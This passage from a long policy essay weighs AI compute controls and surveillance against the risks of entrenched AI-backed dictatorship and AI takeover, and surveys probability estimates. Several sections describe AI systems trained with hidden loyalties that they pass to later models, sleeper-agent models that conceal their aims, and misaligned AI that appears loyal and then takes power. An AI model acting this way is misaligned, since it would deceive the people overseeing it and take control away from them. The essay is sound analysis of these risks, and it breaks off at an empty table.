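All the catch-up times assume that the secret project benefits from new algorithms as fully as a leading developer would, but there are good reasons to doubt this. A pause would leave researchers with less compute for experiments, and Carlsmith expects that to slow progress, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Ho also describes evidence that some improvements help large projects more than small ones. In one experiment, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that compute. If newer methods follow this pattern, a project with 1% of the compute would take longer to catch up than the times in the table.

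Still, I would be surprised if the corrections raised the estimate from two years to twenty. Chip controls of this kind seem able to provide a few years' delay, but one of decades would also require measures aimed at algorithms.

### Watching researchers

Research on algorithms is much harder to police than chips because it depends less on large, expensive and conspicuous equipment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country. Governments already outlaw some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious ban deters most people even if some violators aren't caught. Enforcement is harder between rival countries. American officials might be able to confirm that China isn't building new data centres, but they would find it much harder to rule out a small, state-backed team improving algorithms on uncounted chips.

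To be highly confident that no such team existed anywhere, governments would have to know what individual researchers were working on and whom they were telling. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance this would require "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", even if AI helped to protect privacy. He finds the apparatus for policing compute somewhat scary too, but much less so. He would rather have governments control compute and tighten the limits as algorithms improve. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI this way for at least a few years, and he thinks those would be the most valuable years for safety research.

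Nick Bostrom considered an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For instance, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few people eventually would. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to govern itself, and people's motives vary widely.

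Bostrom illustrates what strong preventive policing might involve with an imagined "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems review the recordings as they arrive, and human officers look at anything suspicious. He warns that despots could abuse such a system, and argues that building the machinery of totalitarianism is a risk even if its builders never mean to use it that way. He thinks the hypothesis gives people a reason to want more capacity for surveillance and global governance, but that they have to weigh it against these dangers.

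A government enforcing limits on today's largest training runs wouldn't need mass surveillance, but it might if dangerous AI became cheap to train. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train. If the compute requirement halves every 8 months and the price of compute falls by 30% a year, as Alexander reports, the cost drops to $10,000 in about eight years. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, it takes a little over four. At that price, the government would have to treat anyone with a modest research budget as a potential suspect.

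This is an argument for starting early. While dangerous systems still need huge data centres, governments can restrain them by watching a few companies, and safety researchers can use the time to make the systems safe or build defences against them. If governments wait until ordinary laboratories can train such systems, only harsh controls may still work. Partly for this reason, Plan A aims to end its deal within a decade or two.

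The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because early controls only postpone the problem unless someone solves it in the meantime. If nobody does, officials will already have an inspectorate, a legal basis for it and a reason to ask for more powers. The Patriot Act's supposedly temporary provisions are a warning that such powers can outlast their planned end dates. Advocates who rely on this argument therefore need to say what would happen when light controls stopped working, and whether they would then let the controls lapse.

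### What governments would monitor under Plan A

The AI Futures Project published Plan A on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is a useful case because it describes enforcement in unusual detail.

Besides the registration and inspections already described, the plan would require customers to get permission before reselling chips. The two governments would move nearly all existing chips to licensed, highly secure data centres, and each would send auditors to the other's sites. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed.

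Most of the chips would be allowed only to run finished models (inference). The proposed safeguards against secret training are limiting the flow of data between groups of chips, wiping the chips' memory regularly, and tapping the connections so that a separate computer can re-run samples of the work. Some of these methods are still rough. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe the memory of one rack of equipment in a way that others could verify, and some of the memory was still not wiped.

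After 2030, the governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but officials wouldn't search people's computers for old ones. AI Futures Project proposes "total research transparency" rather than restricting research on algorithms, so that everyone can see how developers train their systems. This avoids the surveillance of researchers that Carlsmith fears, but it would also let a hidden project read about every improvement.

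*Introducing Plan A* estimates that monitoring would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which hidden projects could use. At the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, a project with 1.5% of the frontier's compute would match a paused frontier in about four years, and at Ho's tenfold rate in under two. But *Introducing Plan A* also calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and gain a decisive advantage. These results can both be right, because an intelligence explosion is a more distant goal than matching a paused frontier, and the hidden share of compute would shrink as new chips went to monitored sites. But if algorithms are improving as fast as Ho thinks, the plan has much less room for error than the paper suggests.

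### The dispute over privacy

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn likes some of Plan A, including its openness about how developers train AI, but thinks the potential for surveillance is "actually quite bad". The taps would give governments physical access to data-centre traffic as readable text. Plan A also predicts that nearly the whole economy will depend on AI by then. People would use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read the traffic could read almost everything that mattered. 1a3orn compares this to giving officials access to every file on your computer.

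The plan does include a promise of zero data retention, meaning that AI companies wouldn't store what consumers typed or the answers they received. 1a3orn thinks this promise offers little protection. On 1a3orn's reading, the plan would cap compute with full zero retention at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with no such promise. If operators reached every cap, about 99.9% of the compute would have no privacy guarantee, and only one part in a million would have the full one.

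Those percentages probably overstate how much private conversation would go unprotected, because much of the unprotected compute would presumably do industrial and scientific work. With 8 billion people in the world, 100 million chips is one for every 80 people, which could support a lot of conversation. But the full guarantee would cover only one chip for every 80,000 people, and a newspaper or a political party might well be among the unprotected users.

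1a3orn's other complaint is that the deal includes elaborate incentives to stop either country from leaving, but nothing comparable to make either one keep its promise about privacy. A government could drop zero retention and leave the rest of the system running. Because the deal bans new open-weight models, people who distrusted the monitored data centres would have no up-to-date alternative.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies to critics of this sort by comparing the plan's chip rules to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register, submit to inspections and prove that their premises are secure. Patients and doctors put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and the country hasn't become a police state. He expects chip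 regulation to be easier, because chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies. He estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

Alexander also argues that the United States already has much of what critics fear. By his account, the Trump administration introduced several chip rules in January 2026 with little public reaction. Chipmakers have to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and show that those customers check their own. They also have to certify that the places where the chips end up are physically secure, and that customers won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. An outside laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the makers report. Alexander ties these rules to a policy of selling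 certain chips to China, so they are a closer precedent for checks on exports than for inspections of every American data centre.

Alexander points out that AI companies already read people's conversations. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned his account months earlier and that about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities. Zero retention for consumers would improve on current practice.

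The medicine comparison works well for factories and data centres, but it doesn't answer 1a3orn's main objection, which is about the taps. It even supports 1a3orn's case a little, because pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so those rules do track the product to its users. A record of someone's AI use could reveal most of what they were thinking about, which is far more than the single fact about a patient's health that a pharmacy record reveals.

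One of the plan's authors conceded to 1a3orn that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with zero retention for a much larger share of the compute. When another commenter warned that terrorists could then use open models to engineer pandemics, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. A government might adopt the plan and then discard its privacy protections, but it could do the same under any other plan.

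### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of this dispute is about engineering. 1a3orn assumes the taps would expose readable text, but they may not have to. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which inspectors receive only signed cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator keeps the text. The inspectors can later pick a random sample to be checked inside a sealed environment, which reports only whether the work was permitted. Tests could show whether this works at scale and at what cost. Other factual questions include how fast algorithms improve, how many chips inspectors would miss, and whether companies would still be giving away leading models in 2030. Alexander doubts they would if training one cost $10 billion.

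That kind of evidence won't settle whether governments would keep their promises. American officials who want a record of someone's conversations now generally have to demand it from the company and give a lawful reason. One commenter on 1a3orn's critique argued that direct access to the hardware would be a substantial escalation because officials could skip that step. Another argued that any plan to spread power could be changed slightly to keep the controls but give the power to whoever runs them, and that governments would always have reason to make that change. The plan's author replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of governments, some of them democratic, is much less dangerous than a single dictator.

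The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because both involve the same equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could gain confidence that each was keeping its commitments. Users also need protection from their own government. Good cryptography could let Chinese inspectors check an American data centre without reading anyone's messages, but it wouldn't stop the American government from ordering the company to hand over those messages.

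## Could entrenched control last forever, and would it be worse than AI takeover?

A government that used AI controls to crush its opponents would do great harm even if it fell ten years later. But critics such as dsj compare entrenched control with extinction because they fear it would never end. Past dictatorships have usually fallen or softened within a few generations, so the comparison depends on AI preventing both.

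### What has ended dictatorships

Most dictatorships end in a few familiar ways: the leader dies and the heirs fight over the succession, soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, crowds grow too large for the police to handle, the economy fails and the ruler can no longer pay supporters, or foreign armies invade. Several of these often happen together, as when a food shortage brings out crowds and the regime's survival depends on whether the army will shoot. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the typical causes of collapse in totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of people's lives.

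The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz have catalogued the world's autocratic regimes from 1946 onward. In a 2020 article with Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Wright and Frantz reported that the typical dictatorship lasted about 10 years between 1946 and 2000, but has lasted nearly 25 years since then. Another autocracy replaced about half of the catalogued regimes that fell, so people can live under dictatorship for much longer than any one regime lasts.

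Lasting forever is far harder than lasting a long time. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of falling would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, because any serious one that remained would eventually bring the regime down.

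### The problem of succession

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the great totalitarian regimes fell quickly because of a built-in weakness or because of bad luck. If they were merely unlucky, a later regime could learn from their mistakes and last much longer.

Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian rule is succession. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) summarises Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian government that lets its future leaders learn from abroad may get a leader who doesn't believe in the system, but if it tries to shield them from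 such comparisons, it risks falling dangerously behind its rivals.

A world government would remove this dilemma because it would have no freer country to compete with or learn from. New technology might also make successors more reliable. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes a passage of his own pointing out that political orientation is partly genetic, so a regime could use genetic tests to keep likely dissenters from power.

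Caplan's political warning applies to AI treaties, though he wasn't writing about them. In a later Econlib post (2008), he puts the chance of a thousand-year world totalitarian government at 5% and argues that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily cause a worse one. An agreement between countries to inspect each other's data centres is a long way from world government, but a single global AI project with the military power to shut down all others would be much closer.

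Some of Caplan's readers thought a carefully planned world federation would be safer than he feared. One argued that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. Another replied that officials already ignore constitutions and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to flee. For AI controls, the reply seems stronger, because a government enforcing them could always justify emergency powers by saying it was hunting for a hidden AI project.

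Caplan may still be giving death too much weight. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people didn't age. But that figure measures time in office, and Caplan is more concerned with what a regime does after its founder has gone. A reader commenting on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggests that successors might be milder because the founder has usually eliminated everyone nearly as ruthless. The reader adds that North Korea may be an exception because its ruling family could choose equally brutal heirs.

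### How AI could remove each cause

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that a permanent regime would then be feasible, though they don't predict that anyone will build one. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its founders' goals for at least millions of years.

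The institution would first need an accurate record of those goals. A written constitution can't cover every situation that later generations will face, so the founders could also store an AI mind that understood what they wanted, or perhaps a digital copy of a human brain, for their successors to consult.

Keeping several copies would protect the institution's data from decay. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five is wrong about once in 100,000. The institution could also spread the copies around the world so that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

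AI would replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey, and *AI-enabled coups* warns that the replacements could be loyal to just one person. These AI replacements wouldn't age. If medicine couldn't keep the ruler alive indefinitely, the ruler could hand power to an AI system with similar goals, which would never need a successor.

Lasting control of this kind requires solving alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough. The AI systems would need only human-level ability. A dominant regime could also ban competitors, which would let it use AI that is slow and expensive to check. If nobody solves even the easier version, they expect misaligned AI to take over.

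The AI systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could keep resetting them to a version it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. Other systems could watch for signs of disloyalty. A very cautious regime could ban the kinds of philosophical inquiry that might change its systems' goals, or halt technological progress.

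Revolt would become much harder if loyal machines outnumbered the population. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant regime might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle in space. Economic failure would also be less dangerous to the regime. AI could make the regime very rich, and a ruler who didn't depend on human workers or soldiers could survive being unable to pay them.

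Foreign rivals are the exception, because loyal AI doesn't remove them unless the regime can also defeat them or bring them under a common government. The argument therefore starts with an institution that already dominates the world.

A ruler wouldn't need all of this at the start. A regime stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to develop better methods, perhaps extending its expected life to centuries. This makes very long-lasting control easier to reach than it looks, because a government could take each step for ordinary security reasons.

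### What facial recognition did to protest in China

AI already helps governments suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province. They collected reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and identified 28,023 contracts between AI companies and police or other security agencies.

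When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, officials' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The researchers couldn't test whether the technology worked by simply comparing places that had more of it with places that had less, because the police buy it where they expect trouble.

The researchers instead used weather that makes unrest more likely, since the police can't influence it. They measured how much unrest this weather produced in places with different amounts of security AI. An additional standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half, though cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

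AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run places buying more technology and having fewer protests. Still, the AI purchases weren't random, as the weather was. The estimate for AI without cameras also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions.

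After buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small step towards a regime that depends on fewer people, but it still needs people to make arrests. The results concern local unrest and are weak evidence about coups or contested successions. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

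The paper's other main finding bears on Caplan's dilemma. Companies that won security contracts after unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Spending on repression also funded innovation, so in this industry, at least, tighter political control didn't make the country fall behind.

### Why a regime might still fall

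Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history. In 2021 he listed lock-in, in which AI makes a society stable for billions of years, among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in*, which began partly as an unfinished report by Riedel, provided one the following year, but its argument still allows for several ways a regime could fail.

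One is value drift, which Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could probably prevent, though they can't rule out every cause. A system that governs the world has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals if those goals aren't separate from the rest of its thinking. Frequent resets would reduce the danger, but a system that had forgotten the past ten years might govern badly. Banning new ideas would be safer only if the regime had no rivals. Otherwise the country would fall behind, and the regime would face Caplan's dilemma again.

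Technical failures may also be harder to prevent than calculations based on the number of copies suggest. Voting among copies corrects errors that occur independently in each one, but not a design flaw they all share or a backdoor that an engineer has hidden in every copy. A regime that replaced millions of officials with copies of one system would lose the protection that comes from officials thinking differently.

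The rulers could also turn on one another. In an Econlib discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, one participant expected factional fights within the Party to destabilise most totalitarian regimes long before an asteroid strike could. AI might help rulers keep a bargain, since they could build systems to enforce it. But each ruler would have a strong reason to build in a secret loyalty to themselves, and the others would know this.

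Outside powers are probably the biggest obstacle to permanent control. A government that captured AI controls in one country would still face other states, some with nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Those states could outcompete it, offer refuge to its opponents or defeat it in a war, though they might not liberate its people.

The case that control could be permanent is weak for a single country and much stronger for a regime that already dominates the world and has AI it can trust. Even for such a regime, the evidence better supports the claim that control might last a very long time than the claim that it would last forever. Whether that difference matters depends on how much weight one gives to people in the distant future.

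### Four bad futures

AI takeover and entrenched control could each vary widely in severity. Misaligned AI systems might kill everyone, or they might take control and let people survive, perhaps comfortably but with no more say over the world than animals have in a nature reserve. Entrenched control could mean a cruel tyranny that runs prison camps for centuries, or a mild oligarchy that lets most people live well as long as they never challenge the few families in charge.

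The badness ratio *r* compares how much value each catastrophe destroys. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If misalignment means extinction, then

*r* = (100 − value of the future under entrenched control) / 100.

A mild oligarchy worth 80 is 20 points worse than the good future, so *r* is 0.2. If life under the regime is on the whole neither better nor worse than having no future, its value is 0 and *r* is 1. A tyranny as bad as the good future is good has a value of −100, so *r* is 2.

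The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an unrecoverable dystopia is an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because both destroy humanity's long-term potential. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that Ord calls the dystopia "enforced" if a small group forces it on everyone else. Outcomes in the same category can still differ in how bad they are. Ord's category covers any regime that destroys most of the future's value, which puts *r* somewhere near 1 or higher on the scale above. dsj's claim that permanent tyranny could be worse than no future requires *r* to be above 1.

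### Would a secure ruler govern well?

Since *r* differs so much between a mild oligarchy and a cruel tyranny, it matters how often entrenched rulers would be cruel. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) is unusually optimistic. Herd estimates that if one person securely controlled an obedient superintelligence, the long-term result would have a 90–99% chance of being good or very good and a 1–10% chance of being very bad.

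Herd argues that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because of their circumstances. They wanted labour or land, they feared that a rival would kill them, and flatterers gave them bad information. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have honest advice and nobody to fear, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Herd expects the average ruler to become a better person over decades of security and reflection.

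He doesn't call this safe, and he would rather slow down or pause. But if the only alternative were a world in which many people control AI that can invent new weapons, he would choose the single ruler.

Caplan writes in *The Totalitarian Threat* that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They were brutal mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with that ambition wouldn't necessarily give it up once rich and safe, and superintelligence would make it easier to achieve.

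Herd debated the question with a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or...* (2026). cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse when the gap in power is larger, and gives the example of King Leopold II of Belgium, who governed Belgians well while his regime in the Congo was horrific. Leopold's character and personal security can't explain the difference, because he ruled both. Herd answers that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, and a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone for it. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour but still treated them badly, and adds that a ruler who had no use for people might prefer to replace them with creatures more to his liking.

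They also disagree about the advice an AI would give a ruler. cousin_it expects rulers to demand an AI that agrees with them, just as many have demanded agreement from human advisers. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter a ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would find it hard to forget having asked. One commenter doubted that comfort leads to moral growth, and imagined a three-year-old who gets everything it asks for and never has to grow up. Another pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape the culture to win admiration. Herd accepted this as a further concern.

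Herd is right that generosity would require little sacrifice, and this is a good reason not to assume that every entrenched regime would resemble Stalin's. But there is no direct evidence of how anyone behaves with unlimited and secure power. One of Herd's main historical examples, Russian serfdom, is based entirely on answers from two AI models.

Herd's optimism also applies only to a ruler with no rivals. A president who captured a licensing office, or a group of governments sharing an AI project, would still have many rivals, and he thinks competition for power makes people worse and favours those who are already bad. So for the regimes that AI controls seem most likely to produce, at least at first, a 1–10% chance of a very bad outcome is probably too low.

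### How the ranking changes with what one values

For someone who counts only people now alive, extinction is usually the worst of the four futures, because it would kill about 8 billion people. A mild oligarchy would let nearly all of them live out their lives, and an AI takeover that left humans in comfort might too. A cruel tyranny would be worse than extinction only if most people would be better off dead than living under it, and most people who lived under Stalin or Mao presumably preferred to go on living. Unless AI makes people live far longer, a permanent tyranny would be little worse on this view than an 80-year one, which would already outlast almost everyone now alive.

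If all future lives count equally, permanence matters a great deal. A terrible century would take up only one part in 10,000 of Huemer's million-year future, but a permanent regime could ruin nearly all of it, even without cruel rulers. If the rulers kept humanity from settling other planets, they might prevent 90% of the lives that would otherwise be possible, and *r* would be about 0.9 even if everyone on Earth was happy. An AI takeover that spared a small human population would be almost as bad as extinction because it would also prevent most future lives.

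If avoiding extreme suffering has priority, the order changes again, and a permanent cruel tyranny becomes much worse than extinction. If suffering counts ten times as much, the tyranny's value falls from −100 to −1,000 and *r* rises to 11. Someone who cared only about suffering might not regard a painless extinction as a loss, and *r* would then have no finite value. But AI takeover isn't necessarily better than tyranny on this view, because misaligned systems might mistreat the survivors or create large numbers of suffering minds.

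The AI systems' own lives might also have value, which would offset part of humanity's loss if the systems took over and flourished. If their future was worth half as much as a good human one, a misalignment catastrophe would mean a loss of 50 points instead of 100, and *r* would double for every kind of regime. If the systems felt nothing, *r* would stay the same.

Concern for AI systems can also count against entrenched control. Finnveden and colleagues warn that constantly resetting and testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might deserve moral consideration too. A regime that relied on billions of AI systems treated this way could be mistreating most of the minds in its territory, even if its human subjects lived well.

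### A range for the badness ratio

The table shows how these judgements combine, using illustrative values. A misalignment catastrophe counts as equivalent to extinction in every row except the last. One average is for a case where 5% of entrenched regimes would be cruel, which is within Herd's range, and the other is for a case where half would be.

| What counts | *r* for a mild oligarchy | *r* for a cruel tyranny | Average *r* if 5% are cruel | Average *r* if half are cruel |
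|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| All future human lives | 0.2 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| The same, but a mild regime keeps humanity on Earth | 0.9 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| All future human lives, with extreme suffering counted tenfold | 0.2 | 11 | 0.74 | 5.6 |
| All future lives, including those of flourishing AI systems | 0.4 | 4 | 0.58 | 2.2 |

A defensible range for *r* is therefore about 0.1 to 6. Someone who cares about people now alive and expects entrenched rulers to be mostly mild would choose a value near the bottom, while someone who gives extreme suffering much greater weight and thinks the rulers are as likely as not to be cruel would choose one near the top. Eight of the ten averages lie between roughly 0.3 and 2.2, so it is hard to defend treating either catastrophe as negligible compared with the other.

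The range is wide partly because nobody knows how AI-backed rulers would behave or how long they would last. It would be wider if the table included regimes that eventually fell, because someone who counts all future lives would give a regime that lasted 200 years an *r* close to zero. Better evidence could narrow the range, but it couldn't settle how much suffering should count against happiness, or whether people who don't yet exist should count as much as people who do. *Democratising Risk* objects to defining existential risk by the value that would be lost, because any such definition relies on a particular group's values. Any single figure for *r* relies on a particular group's values too.

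## How likely is each catastrophe, with strong controls and without them?

Judging a control requires estimating how much it would change the chance of each catastrophe, as well as deciding how much worse one would be than the other. The estimates need to start from a world where governments never adopt strong controls, because power could end up in very few hands there too.

Power is spread fairly widely today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. A handful of people could rule everyone else only after an enormous change. Writers who fear such a change mostly expect AI that can do nearly all the work people do now to cause it.

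### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. A leader might openly acquire a loyal AI workforce. For example, suppose generals buy robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the rushed developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

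The loyalty could also be hidden. A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's engineers with obedient AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation would do the same to its successors. A later generation might eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

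A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack the army's machines. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties more dangerous, because auditors with weaker AI would struggle to find them.

The April 2025 report gives no probability for any of this, and all of it requires AI far more capable than what existed then. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that extreme concentration of power wouldn't be much of a concern if AI stayed at its present level forever. The report also points out that plotters might rely on AI that only seemed loyal. Their coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power itself, so a human coup could be the first stage of a misalignment catastrophe.

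### Could a company outgrow its government?

The leading AI companies are only months apart. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a small lead might become decisive once AI does most AI research. If AI systems double in capability every year, a company that is three months ahead has systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals'. If the doubling time falls to two weeks, the same lead makes them about 90 times as capable.

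The police and the army might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the company's own systems. If the developers had trained the AI to obey the chief executive, it could act against the government while appearing to work for it. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Governments would notice what the company was doing and could intervene. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what the leading systems were trained to value. That would stop the company but give the president the same power.

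Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but points out that this conflicts with reducing the risk of AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves developers less time for safety work. Without strong controls, the number of leading companies would depend on the market and on how fast AI research accelerated.

### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve human interests largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, anyone who keeps employing people falls behind competitors who don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation, much as some oil states can ignore people whose labour they don't need. Voters might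 try to use the state to protect their incomes, but by then AI companies would have the money to influence policy and public opinion.

Hadshar describes what this might look like in the United States. Elections continue, but parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to select their candidates. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best handouts. They are fairly content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

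In Hadshar's story a few people still rule, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also end with no human in charge. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* calls the second outcome a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. Its author is unsure how to divide the probability between the two outcomes. A forecaster who counts gradual disempowerment under both AI takeover and concentrated power will overstate the total risk.

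### How likely is it that a few people take control?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong essay (nonplus, 2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Most of the total involves a head of government, while routes led only by the heads of AI companies add up to about 8%. nonplus puts this figure fairly low mainly because a government can notice when a company is gaining too much power and step in.

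The 23% depends on two large assumptions, that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves alignment. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving and developers then have a 70% chance of solving alignment, the overall figure falls to about 13%. With a 40% chance of solving alignment, it falls to about 7%. These figures are incomplete because small groups might also gain control if one of the assumptions is false. In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at perhaps 50%. If he is right, the first assumption may be tested soon.

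The figures are also less precise than they look. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the figures as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. The definition also excludes a ruling party whose 300 leaders share power, although such a party could be just as hard to remove.

Caplan's older estimate was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. That is a much stricter condition than control by a small group, which might govern mildly, but he allowed far more time for it to be met. Because the two estimates cover different outcomes and periods, they neither confirm nor contradict each other.

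### How likely is a misalignment catastrophe?

The largest survey on this question is by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, who in late 2023 questioned 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. A random subset of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Longterm Wiki describes a range of expert opinion from less than 1% to 99%.

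Another group answered a narrower question about how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording probably affected the answers by several percentage points. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The broader question doesn't specify who or what would disempower humanity, so some answers to it may also reflect fear of human rulers.

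In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so a takeover that left millions alive but powerless wouldn't count. The tournament also came before the AI advances of the past three years.

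Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is more useful for thinking about controls, because it breaks the risk down. He estimated the chance of each step on the way to a catastrophe by 2070, given the steps before it:

- 65% that people can build advanced AI that plans and acts on its own
- 80% that they have strong incentives to build it
- 40% that making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that people still want to use
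- 65% that some of these misaligned systems seek power in ways that do serious damage
- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power
- 95% that the result is an existential catastrophe

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares are at the far end, with a book about superintelligence titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

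| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
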